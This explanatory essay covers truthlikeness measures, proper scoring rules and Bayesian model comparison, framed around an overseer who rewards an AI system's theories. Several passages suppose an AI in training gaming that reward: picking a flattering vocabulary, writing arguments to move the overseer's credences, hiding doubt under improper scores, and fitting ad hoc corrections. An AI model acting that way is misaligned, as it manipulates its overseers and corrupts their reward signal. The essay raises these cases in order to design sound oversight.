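In the 1970s, Tichý and Risto Hilpinen separately proposed starting instead from how much the world would have to change to match the theory. Philosophers call this the likeness approach. For the weather, the simplest measure of distance from the truth is the share of the three factors that a report gets wrong. "Cold, rainy, windy" is then at distance 1/3, "cold, dry, windy" at 2/3, and "cold, dry, still" at 1, a ranking that Popper's definition could not produce.

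Miller objected that these numbers depend on the choice of words. Forecasters could instead classify the weather by whether it is hot, whether it is "minnesotan" and whether it is "arizonan". Minnesotan means hot if and only if rainy, so minnesotan weather is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. Arizonan means hot if and only if windy. These words can describe every kind of weather that the ordinary ones can. The true weather is now hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and the table shows what happens to the three reports.

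| Report in ordinary words | Distance | The same report in the new words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1/3 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2/3 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2/3 |
| Cold, dry, still | 1 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1/3 |

Translation has swapped the best and worst reports, although neither the weather nor the forecasters' claims about it have changed. Translation never makes a true report false, so closeness to the truth seems much less objective than truth. It also seems easier to manipulate, because an AI system that is allowed to choose the vocabulary of its own theory can choose one in which the theory has few errors.

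### Replies to Miller

There is no logical reason to treat "minnesotan", rather than "rainy", as the artificial compound. We define "minnesotan" as "hot if and only if rainy", but Miller's forecasters would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", which has exactly the same form.

Other philosophers hold that some properties mark real divisions in nature, and that only those should count when measuring distance. David Armstrong thought that developed science tells us which properties these are. This view is convincing for the weather, because rain fills a gauge on both hot and cold days, while nobody knows of anything that hot rainy days and cold dry days have in common.

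It is less convincing in physics, where several descriptions can be equally natural. Suppose two stars lie on a line, 10 and 20 units from a fixed point. Theory A puts them at 12 and 22, and theory B at 11 and 19. If the overseer adds up the errors in the two positions, A is off by 4 and B by 2, so B is closer. If the overseer instead adds the error in the first star's position to the error in the gap between the stars, A is off by 2 and B by 3, so A is closer. Astronomers use both positions and gaps, and which theory is better depends on whether they want to point a telescope at the stars or work out how strongly the stars attract each other.

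The appeal to nature is also hard for an overseer to apply in a new field, where finding the right concepts is part of the problem. An overseer who learns only that it is rainy can justify ranking "cold, rainy, windy" above "cold, dry, windy" in ordinary words, because the reports differ only about rain. That justification fails in the new words, since the second report is closer if the day turns out hot, rainy and windy. The overseer could assign credences to the rival vocabularies and average over them, but the score would then depend on more guesses.

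Tichý denied that the two vocabularies express the same claims. In ordinary words, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one term, while the corresponding descriptions in the new words differ in three. If such relations are part of what a description means, the supposed translations change the meaning, and the two rankings do not contradict each other. This avoids the paradox but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could observe the same weather and have the same evidence, yet one could be close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common measure between them. An overseer could not compare Newton's theory with Einstein's either, because their concepts of mass and velocity differ.

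The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, who has worked on the problem since the 1970s, accepts that inquirers choose their language. In *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, he proposes comparing rival theories within a framework that includes the vocabulary of both. That helps with Newton and Einstein, since physicists can write both theories as equations for the same measurable quantities. But combining the vocabularies does not determine how much each word should count. If all five weather words count equally, the three reports tie because each is wrong on three of the five.

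Popper's project needed a measure that doesn't depend on vocabulary, and no reply provides one. An overseer can do without it by naming the quantities and weights before seeing any theory. The system then can't pick a vocabulary that makes its theory look closer to the truth, and the score measures closeness in the respects the overseer chose.

### Reports that leave something out

"Cold" is a report too, but it leaves rain and wind open and so allows four kinds of weather, at different distances from the truth. Philosophers disagree about how to turn those distances into one number. The simplest rule takes the distance of the closest case that the report allows. Tichý and Graham Oddie take the average over all the allowed cases. Niiniluoto's rule, min-sum, combines the closest case with the sum of the distances:

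min-sum distance = ⅔ × (distance of the closest case) + ⅓ × (sum of distances over the allowed cases ÷ sum over all possible cases)

The weights of ⅔ and ⅓ come from an example in *Approaching probabilistic laws* (Niiniluoto, 2021) that scores the claim that all swans are white. For the weather, the distances of all eight possible cases add up to 4. The table applies the three rules to a hot, rainy and windy day. Lower numbers mean closer to the truth.

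| Report | True? | Closest case | Average | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot | Yes | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Hot or not hot | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hot, rainy, still | No | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Cold | No | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cold, dry, still | No | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The closest-case rule gives the report "hot or not hot" a perfect score because it measures how close a report is to being true, not how close it is to the whole truth. A system trained on this rule would learn to be vague.

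Averaging corrects this and ranks the mostly right "hot, rainy, still" above the empty truth. But it can also score a more informative truth below a less informative one. There are eight planets, so "there are 8, 19 or 20" and "there are 8, or anything from 10 to 20" are both true, and the first rules out more. Yet the first has an average error of 7.7 planets, and the second 6.4. Popper's followers regard this as a refutation of averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the result by dropping the 8 from both statements. "19 or 20" is then plainly further from the truth than "anything from 10 to 20", and it would be odd if adding the 8 back to both reversed the order.

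Min-sum always ranks the more informative of two truths higher, and it still ranks some falsehoods above some truths. But it penalizes a forecaster for keeping equally good options open. The report "exactly two of hot, rainy and windy hold" allows three cases, each wrong on one factor. It scores 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 for any one of those cases reported alone, so an AI system that could not tell the cases apart would do better to report just one and leave out its uncertainty. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the closest case gets more than about 0.73 of the total weight, "hot or not hot" ranks above "hot, rainy, still".

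Oddie has an argument that favours averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* sets out three principles that anyone who thinks in terms of likeness should find attractive:

- If every case that a report allows is equally far from the truth, the report is at that distance too.
- Replacing one allowed case with a closer one never makes the report worse.
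- The size of the improvement depends only on the two distances and the number of cases.

Averaging over the cases, weighted or unweighted, is the only rule that satisfies all three. However, any averaging rule that also ranks informative truths above uninformative ones, as Popper wanted, must put every falsehood below every truth. That brings back one of the results that discredited Popper's definition. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, concludes that the approaches are compatible "but only just", and that the drawbacks of combining them are too great.

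Fifty years after the proof, philosophers still have no agreed definition of closeness to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2022 revision reports little consensus on even the most promising approach. The debate has also spread to credences. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) defends a unified account against Oddie's claim that rewarding closeness conflicts with rewarding honesty.

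### Estimating closeness without the truth

Every distance so far took the true weather as an input, which the overseer lacks. Niiniluoto's solution is to estimate. The overseer lists the possible complete truths C, gives each a credence in the light of the evidence E, and averages the closeness of a theory H to each of them:

estimated closeness of H = sum over all C of P(C | E) × (closeness of H to C)

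Closeness here is 1 minus distance. Suppose there are only two factors, and the overseer has credence 1/2 that it is hot and rainy and 1/2 that it is cold and dry.

| Report | Probability | Closeness if hot and rainy | Closeness if cold and dry | Estimated closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and rainy | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hot and dry | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

"Hot and dry" is certainly false, but it is also sure to be half right, so it ties with a report that has an even chance of being completely right. The tie breaks as soon as the evidence favours one side. If the credence in hot and rainy is 0.6, the report "hot and rainy" scores 0.6, while "hot and dry" still scores 0.5.

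A report that has no chance of being true can also have a higher estimated closeness than any report that might be true. Suppose an overseer is certain that exactly one of hot, rainy and windy is false, and thinks each is equally likely to be the false one. "Hot, rainy, windy" cannot be true, but it is wrong on only one factor in every case, so its estimated closeness is 2/3. Each of the three reports that might be true is perfect in one case and wrong on two factors in the other two, so its estimated closeness is 5/9. This answers the puzzle about Newton's zero probability, because a theory that everyone knows to be false can still score highly if it is close to every answer that might be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* notes the converse, that an empty truth has a probability of one but a low estimated closeness.

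The estimate depends on the true answer being on the overseer's list. If it is missing, the credences can only measure how close a theory is to the wrong answers. In the two-factor case, an overseer who never considered "cold and rainy" would give that report a score of 1/2 on a day when it was exactly right.

The overseer's credences also have to be sound. On a hot and rainy day, an overseer with a credence of 0.9 in "cold and dry" scores that report 0.9, although its actual closeness to the truth is zero. Honest mistakes of this kind shrink as evidence comes in, but a system in training can also cause errors. It gets more reward if it writes arguments that move the overseer's credences towards its own theory, whether or not the arguments are good.

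Miller's problem also returns, because the overseer must first choose a measure of distance. If the two factors are "hot" and "minnesotan", both of the overseer's possible truths are minnesotan and "hot and dry" is not. On the same evidence, the estimated closeness of "hot and dry" then drops to 1/4, while that of "hot and rainy" rises to 3/4.

Under favourable conditions, the estimate approaches the real value. Philosophers have shown this for simple languages that can only describe which kinds of thing exist, provided every existing kind eventually turns up in the evidence. Scientists can't be sure their evidence will be that complete. In 1850, for example, astronomers had only slow-moving bodies to measure.

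Adding a true claim to a false theory can move the theory further from the truth, so an overseer can't safely avoid the estimate by rewarding each true claim that a system adds. Suppose a theory implies that there are either 7 planets or 100, when there are 8. Adding the true claim that there are more than 7 leaves only 100, which is much further from 8 than the original theory was.

### What Newton would get

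Niiniluoto attributes the success of Newton's theory in engineering to its axioms being close to the truth, and ranks special relativity above it because relativity explains several phenomena more accurately. Inferring closeness from accuracy is reasonable but fallible, as the harbour tide table showed. Putting a number on how close Newton's theory is to the truth is harder, because its laws relate continuous quantities and so can't be scored by counting wrong factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extending the likeness approach to first-order and higher-order frameworks* finds no good general method that covers such quantities together with ordinary properties and relations.

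For a single quantitative law, though, Niiniluoto has a workable measure of closeness to the truth. He treats the law and the true law as curves, takes either the area between them or the largest gap as the distance, and defines closeness as 1/(1 + distance). Newton's formula for momentum is mass times velocity, and the relativistic formula is the same product divided by √(1 − v²/c²). The table treats the relativistic formula as the true law, and gives speed as a fraction of the speed of light c and momentum in units of the body's mass times c.

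| Range of speeds | Newton's closeness by area | Newton's closeness by largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14% of the speed of light | 0.99995 | 0.9986 |
| Up to 90% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Up to the speed of light | 0.67 | 0 |

An overseer can therefore give the same formula almost full reward or none, depending on the range of speeds and the choice between area and gap. Changing the units would also change the size of the reward, though not the order of two rival formulas. Over the full range, the area is 1/2 in these units, but for a one-kilogram body with speeds in kilometres per second it is about 45 billion, and closeness falls to practically zero. Niiniluoto also acknowledges that this kind of distance does not reflect a law's mathematical form. A bare table of numbers that matched Newton's momenta would get the same reward as Newton's formula.

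These marks come from someone who knows relativity. In 1850, an overseer with practically all their credence on Newton's formula would have given it an estimated closeness of about 1 at every speed. Einstein's formula would have scored about 0.67 by area over the full range, because the area between two curves is the same whichever one is the truth. Both formulas would have scored close to 1 at the speeds astronomers had observed, so the overseer would have marked Einstein's down only at speeds where it was right and Newton's was wrong. Reserving some credence for laws nobody had thought of would not have helped, because an overseer cannot calculate a theory's distance from a law nobody has written down.

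## Guessing the number of planets: can an honest scoring rule reward near misses?

An overseer who can wait for the answer can collect forecasts now and grade them when it arrives, without having to estimate how close a theory comes to it. Suppose the question is how many planets orbit the Sun, and the answer turns out to be eight. One forecaster was sure of seven and another was sure of one. Both were wrong, but seven is a much better answer than one, and a well-informed astronomer would have given it in 1800. A scoring rule that encourages approximately true theories like Newton's should give the forecaster who said seven a better score. It should also be proper, so that forecasters expect to gain nothing by misreporting their credences. Philosophers disagree about how far one rule can do both.

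### Scores that ignore distance

Both forecasters gave the true answer a probability of zero, which is all that the log score looks at, so both get minus infinity.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also looks at the credences in the other answers. It is a penalty, so lower is better:

Brier score = sum over all answers of (credence in the answer − truth value of the answer)²

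The truth value is 1 for the true answer, eight, and 0 for every other answer. The forecaster who said seven is penalized 1 for having full credence in seven and 1 for having none in eight, for a Brier score of 2. The forecaster who said one also scores 2. They still tie if each puts 0.1 on eight and 0.9 on their wrong answer, since both then have a Brier score of 1.62 and a log score of −2.30.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce suggested that a score could reward closeness to the truth by covering more claims. Kepler was sure that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse, which is slightly wrong, but as a result he believed many more truths than Copernicus, who was sure it is a circle. Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, shows that this fails if every claim counts equally, because all wrong answers then tie, as they did under Popper's definition. The forecaster who said one misses the truth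 that there are at least six planets, which the forecaster who said seven gets right, but makes up for it by being right that there are "one or eight".

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace therefore proposed giving some claims more weight than others. "At least six" would then count for more than "one or eight".

### The ranked probability score

Meteorologists had already been using a score of this kind. The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969 for answers that come in an order, gives all its weight to claims of the form "there are at most k planets":

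ranked probability score = sum over k of (credence in "at most k" − truth value of "at most k")²

With eight planets, "at most k" is false for every k up to seven and true from eight onwards. The forecaster who said seven is wrong only about "at most seven" and gets a penalty of 1. The forecaster who said one is wrong about all seven statements from "at most one" to "at most seven" and gets a penalty of 7. For anyone who is certain, the penalty is the difference between their guess and the true number of planets.

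To see that the score is proper, take a single claim with two possible outcomes, such as "there are at most seven planets". A forecaster has a real credence of p in it and reports q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty for this one claim by honestly reporting p. The ranked probability score adds up one such penalty for each k, and an honest forecast minimizes the expected value of each.

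The squares matter, even though dropping them seems to give an even better measure of closeness. The penalty would then be the average number of planets by which the forecast missed. *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (Schoenfield 2022) describes a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in eight planets and 0.1 in one planet. The table shows the penalty this forecaster should expect for each of three possible reports.

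| Report | Expected ranked probability score | Expected average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on one (honest) | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on seven | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Certain of eight | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the overseer penalises the average miss, the forecaster scores better by moving its remaining credence from "one planet" to "seven planets", although no evidence favours seven, and better still by claiming to be certain. An AI system trained on this penalty would learn to hide its doubts. Under the ranked probability score, the honest report receives the lowest penalty of the three.

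### Oddie's theorem

Oddie argues that no score of this general kind can be proper and also reward closeness to the truth. Such scores assign a penalty to each claim about the answer and take a weighted sum of the penalties. The penalty for a claim depends only on the forecaster's credence in it and whether it is true. It runs from 0 to 1, and a credence of 0.3 in a truth gets the same penalty as a credence of 0.7 in a falsehood.

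His requirement for respecting closeness, which he calls Proximity, has two parts:

- Suppose a forecaster spreads credence over several answers. Moving all of it to whichever of those answers is closest to the truth never makes the forecast less accurate.
- Replacing one of the answers with a closer one always makes the forecast more accurate, and replacing it with an equally close one changes nothing.

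Oddie's proof uses an example about hot and rainy weather, but the same steps work for the number of planets when the weights depend on how close each claim is to the truth.

1. Let i be the penalty for a credence of one half. A forecaster who really has that credence in a claim expects to pay i by reporting it. Pretending to be certain costs 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 1/2 on average. If the score is proper, i cannot be more than 1/2, and a short further argument shows that it cannot equal 1/2 either.
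2. Compare a forecaster who is sure of seven with one who splits evenly between seven and nine. Seven and nine are equally far from eight, so Proximity requires the forecaster who is sure of seven to do at least as well.
3. The two forecasters disagree only about claims that allow seven but not nine, or nine but not seven. Pair each such claim with the one you get by swapping seven and nine. "Seven or eight", for example, goes with "eight or nine". The claims in a pair are either both true or both false, and they are equally close to the truth, so they have equal weight.
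4. In each pair, the forecaster who is sure of seven gets one claim exactly right and the other completely wrong, and so pays 0 + 1. The forecaster who splits has a credence of one half in both and pays 2i, which is less than 1.
5. Splitting therefore costs less, which breaks Proximity, unless all these claims have a weight of zero.
6. But "seven or eight" is closer to the truth than "one or seven", so it must have more weight, and its weight cannot be zero.

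Oddie uses a weather example to reach the same result when the weights are fixed whatever the truth is. The pairing then removes the weight from almost everything except "it is hot if and only if it is rainy" and its negation. A score based on those two claims would give a perfect score to someone who was sure of cold, dry weather on a hot, rainy day. Oddie shows that such a score also violates Proximity.

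Oddie considers three ways around the proof. The first is to let penalties grow without limit, as in the log score. Anyone who is certain of a false claim with nonzero weight then gets an infinite penalty, so the forecasters who said seven and one tie again. The second is to replace propriety with the requirement that the penalty curve never bends downwards. If the curve has to bend upwards everywhere, i is again below 1/2 and the proof still works. If straight lines are allowed, the average miss meets the requirement, but it rewards false certainty. The third is to stop adding up separate penalties, so that the penalty for an error about one claim can depend on the forecaster's other credences. Oddie has no proof against this option but thinks its prospects are poor.

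### Is Proximity too strong?

Schoenfield answers that people can value closeness without accepting Proximity. In her example, there are three planets. One forecaster is certain there are four, and another splits their credence evenly between two and four. Each misses by one planet on average, and neither has any credence in the truth. Under Proximity, the forecaster who splits cannot be the more accurate, yet the ranked probability score, where lower is better, is 1 for the certain forecaster and 0.5 for the one who splits.

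Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, defends this kind of verdict. A good forecaster has high credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods. The two forecasters give the truth equally low credence, but only one has put all their credence in a single falsehood. Dunn compares this to the difference between believing something false and suspending judgement among several false options. On this view, accuracy includes both closeness to the truth and avoiding overcommitment.

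Schoenfield works out exactly how the two combine. Take the false claims about the number of planets that the score covers, counting both "at most" and "at least" claims. With three planets these are "at most two", "at least four" and so on. The forecaster's credences in them add up to the average miss, and the ranked probability score is the sum of their squares. If evenness is 1 minus the sum of the squares divided by the square of the sum, it follows that

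ranked probability score = (average miss)² × (1 − evenness)

Being sure of four planets has an evenness of 0, and splitting between two and four has an evenness of 1/2. This difference in evenness accounts for the whole difference between 1 and 0.5.

The ranked probability score can favour a forecast spread evenly around the truth over one whose answers are closer to it. Suppose there are eight planets. A forecaster who splits between six and seven misses by 1.5 on average, while one who splits between six and ten misses by 2, yet their penalties are 1.25 and 1. The first forecaster gets the larger penalty because they were certain that there were at most seven planets. Schoenfield admits that cases like this are ugly. But she also proves that when two answers are on the same side of the truth and a forecast gives more credence to the farther one, swapping the two credences always improves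 the score. This guarantee is weaker than Proximity, but it is enough to rank seven planets above one.

Dunn also argues against ignoring distance altogether. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis had defended the log score by arguing that ruling out a false answer should never make a forecast worse. Dunn replies that true evidence can mislead. Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.1 in eight planets, 0.6 in seven and 0.3 in one, and then learns that there are not seven. The remaining credences rise in proportion, to 0.25 in eight and 0.75 in one. The log score improves from −2.30 to −1.39, but the ranked probability score goes from 1.35 to 3.94, almost three times as bad, because the forecaster now thinks there is probably only one planet. An overseer who cares about near misses should side with Dunn.

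### Answers that do not lie on a line

The ranked probability score requires the possible answers to have an order, and rival theories seldom do. Schoenfield proved her results for numbers and for lists of yes-or-no factors, such as hot and rainy, but left the general case open. McCutcheon (2020) settled it in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, showing that for any finite set of possible answers, and any way of measuring the distances between them, there is a proper score that rewards closeness in roughly Schoenfield's sense.

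A scoring rule can reward near misses by adding up log scores for every pair of answers, treating each pair as a single answer and giving more weight to pairs whose answers are close together. When the truth is eight, credence in seven counts as correct for the pair "seven or eight", which has a large weight.

Suppose the only possible answers are one, seven and eight, the true answer is eight, and each pair of answers has a weight of 1/(1 + the distance between them). A forecast with 0.2 on eight, 0.7 on seven and 0.1 on one gets a penalty of 0.43. Swapping the credences in seven and one raises the penalty to 0.85. The ordinary log score is −1.61 in both cases.

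This guarantee covers only forecasts that give the truth some credence. The forecasters who were certain of seven and of one both get an infinite penalty, as under the log score. McCutcheon leaves open whether a score with an upper limit could give the same guarantee for every set of answers.

### Does the right score depend on the purpose?

Douven argues in *Scoring in Context* that no single rule is right for every question. Suppose one forecaster gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to A, B and C, another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the answer is C. If the letters stand for election candidates, the forecasts look equally good, and the Brier and log scores rate them equally. If the letters are a student's exam grade, the first forecast looks better, because a B is closer to a C than an A is. The ranked probability score, which Douven divides by the number of answers minus one, takes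 this into account and gives the first forecaster 0.185 and the second 0.305, where lower is better. Using that score for the election would favor the first forecaster only because B is next to C in the alphabet.

Douven also examines an alternative that keeps the Brier score over separate answers but penalizes credence more heavily in answers further from the truth. He proves that every such rule is improper. In his example, a teacher with credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the three grades would expect to score better by reporting 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. A teacher who adopts those numbers as credences will then expect to score better by reporting yet another set. After 442 rounds, the process settles at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083. Two colleagues who start from different credences end up with the same numbers, so the final forecast depends on the scoring rule and not on the student.

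He still sees a use for improper rules in judging forecasts after the event. For example, a company could use one to choose between applicants who don't know how it scores their answers. This defence does not apply to an AI system in training, because training reinforces whatever scores well, even if the system is never shown the formula.

Mărginean, who defends a unified account of closeness and credence against Oddie, faces the same difficulty. He proposes that the overseer set the weights only once the truth is known, and score only answers that exclude each other. This blocks the last step of Oddie's proof, because "seven or eight" no longer gets a score of its own. But the proposal makes the weights on false answers depend on their distance from the truth, and Mărginean does not show that the resulting rule is proper. Douven's theorem gives a strong reason to think it is not. The proposal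 could help someone review past forecasts, but as a reward it would encourage misreporting.

### Scores as averages over decisions

So far the argument for squared penalties has been that they keep forecasters honest. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) uses a theorem that Mark Schervish proved in 1989 to give them a practical meaning. A proper score measures the expected loss to someone who will act on a credence but does not yet know which decisions they will face.

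Suppose a museum is choosing between a small hall of planets, with room for seven, and a large one. Building the small hall costs it q if there are more than seven planets, and building the large hall costs it 1 − q if there are at most seven, in units that make the two costs add up to 1. The museum minimizes its expected cost by building the small hall whenever its credence in "at most seven" is above q.

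Now suppose that nobody knows q and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. There are in fact eight planets, and the museum's credence in "at most seven" is x. It builds the wrong hall, and loses q, whenever q is below x. Its average loss over all values of q is x²/2. If the claim had been true, the average loss would have been (1 − x)²/2. These are half the Brier score's squared penalties.

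The ranked probability score does the same for a series of decisions, one for each possible size of hall. Since there are eight planets, a museum that is sure there are seven decides wrongly only about a hall for seven, while a museum that is sure there is one decides wrongly about every size from one to seven. The nearer answer is more useful because it leads to fewer wrong decisions.

This also explains why proper scores reward evenness. Full credence in one falsehood leads to an average loss of 1/2, while credences of one half in two falsehoods lead to average losses of 1/8 each, or 1/4 in total. Schoenfield takes this as a reason to accept how proper scores treat Oddie's cases.

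Other proper scores correspond to other expectations about q. The log score gives extra weight to decisions where q is close to 0 or 1. In Levinstein's example, credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 that a house will burn down lead to very different choices about insurance, so a score that hardly distinguishes them would be a bad guide. An overseer would have the same reason to prefer something like the log score for an AI system that forecasts whether bridges will collapse.

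The right measure of distance also depends on the decision. A host ordering chairs for fifteen guests would rather hear fourteen than thirteen. But Schoenfield points out that if the guests will play a game in pairs, the host needs to know whether the number is odd, so thirteen is the closer answer.

### An outcome and a distance

All these rules need an outcome that arrives later and a distance that the overseer fixes beforehand. In 1800, a score based on the known planets would have given full marks to a forecast of seven and penalized a forecast of eight, which is today's count. Even the count of planets can change after the overseer has rewarded a forecast. Astronomers counted nine after they found Pluto, went back to eight when they reclassified it, and would return to nine if they found another planet further out. For a theory of what some units in a neural network are for, no such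 outcome ever arrives, so these rules can only score the theory's predictions about the network's outputs.

Miller's weather words showed that the choice of vocabulary can reverse a ranking by distance from the truth. Numerical guesses also require a choice of distance measure. Mărginean describes a house that contains 90 human legs, where everyone is known to have two. Although 91 is nearer to 90, a guess of 94 seems better because an odd number cannot be right. If the overseer chooses the distance measure after seeing the answer, forecasters cannot know which errors will be penalized most, and the proof that honesty is their best strategy no longer applies.

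### What Newton would get

Most predictions in physics are about continuous quantities. For these, statisticians replace the sum over k in the ranked probability score with an area, so the penalty has the same units as the quantity. If a prediction is one exact number, the penalty is the size of its error. A prediction with error bars can be treated as a bell curve whose standard deviation is the stated error.

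Newton's laws underestimate the advance of Mercury's perihelion by about 43 arcseconds a century. The table compares four forecasts, assuming that Einstein's prediction is exactly right and that the measurement uncertainty is 0.65 arcseconds.

| Forecast | Ranked probability penalty, in arcseconds | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, one exact number | 43 | −∞ |
| Newton, give or take 0.65 | 42.6 | about −2,190 |
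| Newton, give or take 43 | 25.9 | −5.2 |
| Einstein, give or take 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.5 |

An AI system that reported Newton's prediction with an honest margin of 43 arcseconds would avoid the disastrous log scores of the overconfident versions. Its ranked probability penalty would fall by only about 40%, because the centre of the forecast is still wrong. For a stone dropped from a tower, the effect of relativity is far too small to measure with a stopwatch, so Newton's and Einstein's predictions would score the same. Both results are close to what an overseer should want.

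But the system could do better on Mercury without a better theory. Once Le Verrier had published the 38-arcsecond discrepancy, the system could have added 38 to Newton's figure by hand and cut its error to about 5. With the modern value, it would add 43 and match Einstein's score exactly. These rules score only the forecast, so a fitted correction gets the same score as an explanation that gives the same forecast.

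These scores also reward honesty about errors only where somebody takes a measurement, so in 1850 they could not have penalized a system for overstating the accuracy of Newton's laws at half the speed of light.

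## Two wrong coins: comparing models when none is true

An overseer with many measurements can add up the log scores of rival theories and see which total is higher. Bayesian comparison works the same way. The probability a theory gives to a series of independent results is the product of the probabilities it gives to each one, and the logarithm of that product is the theory's total log score. If two theories start with equal credence, then by Bayes' theorem the odds between them after the results are the ratio of their products, called the likelihood ratio. When one of the theories is true, it will almost certainly have the higher total given enough data, but the method behaves much worse when both are false.

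### Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, and the overseer has only two models of it. One gives heads a probability of 0.4 on every toss, the other 0.6, so they are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Therefore

log of the likelihood ratio = (heads − tails) × log 1.5

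The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405. Heads minus tails averages zero for a fair coin, but its typical size in one experiment is 100, the square root of the number of tosses. The log of the likelihood ratio is therefore typically about 40.5 in size, which means odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one.

| Heads | Heads minus tails | Log of the likelihood ratio | Probability of the 0.6 model |
|---|---|---|---|
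| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5,005 | 10 | 4.1 | 0.983 |
| 5,010 | 20 | 8.1 | 0.9997 |
| 5,050 | 100 | 40.5 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Yang and Zhu (2018) give this example in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. They calculate that only about 9% of such experiments leave the probability of either model between 0.01 and 0.99. With a million tosses, the figure falls below 1%, so more data makes false certainty more common. That certainty favours each coin half the time.

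The odds are correct for someone who knows that one of the two models is true. The 0.6 model predicts about 2,000 more heads than tails, and the 0.4 model predicts about 2,000 more tails than heads. The actual excess of 100 heads is far from both predictions, but slightly closer to the 0.6 model's. An overseer who tested that model by itself would notice the problem at once, because it predicts 6,000 heads with a standard deviation of 49, and 5,050 is 19 standard deviations too few.

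### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The total log score does measure a kind of closeness to the truth. If g(x) is the true probability of each outcome x, and f(x) is the model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth is

D = sum over x of g(x) × [log g(x) − log f(x)]

This is how far the model's log score falls short, on average, of the score that the true probabilities would earn. It is zero only if the model is exactly right. For both coin models it is 0.0204 per toss, or about 204 over 10,000 tosses. The two models typically finish about 40 apart, while each is about 200 behind a model that gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the overseer had included that model, even with a prior probability of one in a million, it would have easily beaten both.

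The term with log g(x) is the same for every model, so the model with the highest average log score has the smallest divergence. The overseer can therefore estimate the difference between two models' divergences from the outcomes, without knowing g. This improves on the philosophers' measures of closeness, which took the truth as an input. But the comparison doesn't show how far either model is from the truth, so the overseer can be confident that one model is better even when both are bad.

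Even when one model is closer to the truth, chance can hide its advantage for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 model with one that predicts 0.42, which is less wrong than 0.6. Over 1,000 tosses, the better model should lead by about 7 in total log score, but chance typically shifts the difference by about 11. In 14.8% of such experiments, the worse model ends up with a probability above 0.99. Errors like this occur in more than 1% of experiments at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses. They are this frequent because the two models err in opposite directions. When the 0.42 model is compared with the 0.4 model instead, its expected lead is the same, but chance shifts the difference by only about 1.3, because each toss changes both scores by nearly the same amount.

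### Better instruments lower a false theory's score

Most measurements in physics are numbers with a standard error σ. Suppose that a theory's prediction is off by a fixed amount b, and that the overseer treats it as a bell curve of width σ. Its log score then includes the term −(measurement − prediction)²/(2σ²). If the theory were true, the squared gap would average σ², from noise alone. For the false theory it averages σ² + b². The error therefore costs the theory, on average,

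b² / (2σ²)

per measurement, which is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two bell curves. Halving the standard error quadruples the cost. The table applies this to the 43 arcseconds a century that Newton's laws miss in the advance of Mercury's perihelion, and compares Newton with a theory that predicts the advance exactly.

| Standard error of the measurement, in arcseconds | Newton's average loss | Odds against Newton |
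|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 43 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 0.65 | 2,188 | 10⁹⁵⁰ to 1 |

Newton's laws are the same in every row. With a standard error of 10 arcseconds, they already score worse than a forecast that the advance lies between 0 and 1,000 arcseconds, which scores −6.9 however good the instrument is. Adding a margin of error of 43 arcseconds to Newton's prediction keeps the score from collapsing, as it did for single forecasts, but the overseer or the AI system has to know that the margin is needed.

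Precise instruments also make the coin problem worse. A rival theory that overshot Mercury's advance by 43 arcseconds would be exactly as wrong as Newton's. Yet the noise in one modern measurement would typically make their log scores differ by about 130, enough to make a Bayesian overseer certain that one of them is true.

### Family trees of species

Biologists reconstruct the family trees of species by comparing DNA, and many use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each possible tree. The first such calculation gave a tree of five apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Since then, so many groupings of species have come out at 100% that biologists commonly print only the lower figures. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why different assumptions about how DNA changes can yield conflicting trees from the same data, each with near-certain support.

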